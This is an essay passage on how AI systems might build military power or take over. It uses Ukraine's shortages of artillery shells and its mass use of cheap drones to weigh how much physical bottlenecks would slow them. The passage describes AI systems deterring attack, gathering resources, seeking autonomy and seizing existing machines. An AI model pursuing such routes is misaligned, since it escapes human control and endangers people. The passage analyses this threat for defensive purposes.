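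However, being able to threaten damage can be enough. Karnofsky suggests that a group of AI systems could acquire enough destructive potential to make people hesitate to attack it, as many fairly small countries have. The AI systems wouldn't have to match their rivals' industry, just as those countries don't. While people hesitated, the systems could earn money, find allies and expand. This would fail if people recognized the danger early and thought a fight was worth the losses. Karnofsky thinks it would be clear that the systems were seeking autonomy and gathering resources, but that people could easily remain unsure how large the threat was.

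### Shells and drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows how far ingenuity can make up for a shortage of industrial capacity. Artillery shells are an old product, and making more of them required no new ideas. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, but delivered only about half on time. The United States was making about 14,000 of its standard 155-millimeter shells a month when Russia invaded in February 2022. By mid-2025 it was making about 40,000 a month, far below the 100,000 it had planned to reach that October.

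Money and engineers could not quickly replace the missing plants. Shell makers need forges, machine tools, propellant and explosives. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and did not sign a contract for a new plant until November 2024.

In March 2024 CNN reported NATO estimates that Russia was making about 250,000 artillery munitions a month, or 3 million a year, while the United States and Europe together could make about 1.2 million a year for Ukraine. Yet the combined economies of the United States and Europe were more than ten times the size of Russia's. The size of each side's economy was therefore a poor guide to how many shells it could fire.

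Ukraine made up for part of the shortage with small drones that a pilot steers by video. Each drone costs a few hundred dollars, compared with several thousand for a shell. Ukraine's defense ministry bought more than 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. They also estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's attack drones never reached their targets.

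Drone production could grow much faster than shell production because it relied on factories that already existed. The motors, batteries and cameras came largely from Chinese companies that made them for hobbyists and consumer electronics, and small workshops in Ukraine could assemble them. An AI system facing a shortage of weapons factories would probably look for other designs that use parts already made for civilian products.

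Drones are only a partial substitute for shells, because they carry much less explosive, and bad weather and jamming can stop them. Russia also built its own drones, and through mid-2025 neither side had used them to achieve a decisive breakthrough. A clever design helps most until the other side copies it, which might not take long if both sides have plenty of AI designers.

The war also shows that destroying machines can be much cheaper than building them. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones to attack bombers at bases deep inside Russia. US officials estimated that the attack destroyed about ten aircraft, of types that Russia no longer makes. Ukraine spent a year and a half preparing the attack. That planning made a small number of cheap drones very effective, but Ukraine still needed the drones and people to get them into place.

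### Build-up and takeover

Physical bottlenecks are strong evidence against a sudden arms build-up from nothing. A group of AI systems with unlimited cognitive labor but only a few machines could not equip a large army within months, and people would probably notice its mines and factories. In some accounts of superintelligence, which Karnofsky summarizes but doesn't rely on, an AI system invents powerful weapons that are quick and cheap to build. Physical bottlenecks weaken these accounts to the extent that the weapons need new kinds of factories. They matter much less if existing factories can make all the parts, as they could for Ukraine's drones.

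Physical bottlenecks barely affect a takeover that uses existing machines and the people who operate them. Whether it could succeed depends on how much access people give AI systems, whether the systems coordinate, and whether workers notice and refuse to go along. A company that wants protection from this should therefore focus more on what it lets its AI systems control than on how long it takes to build a factory.
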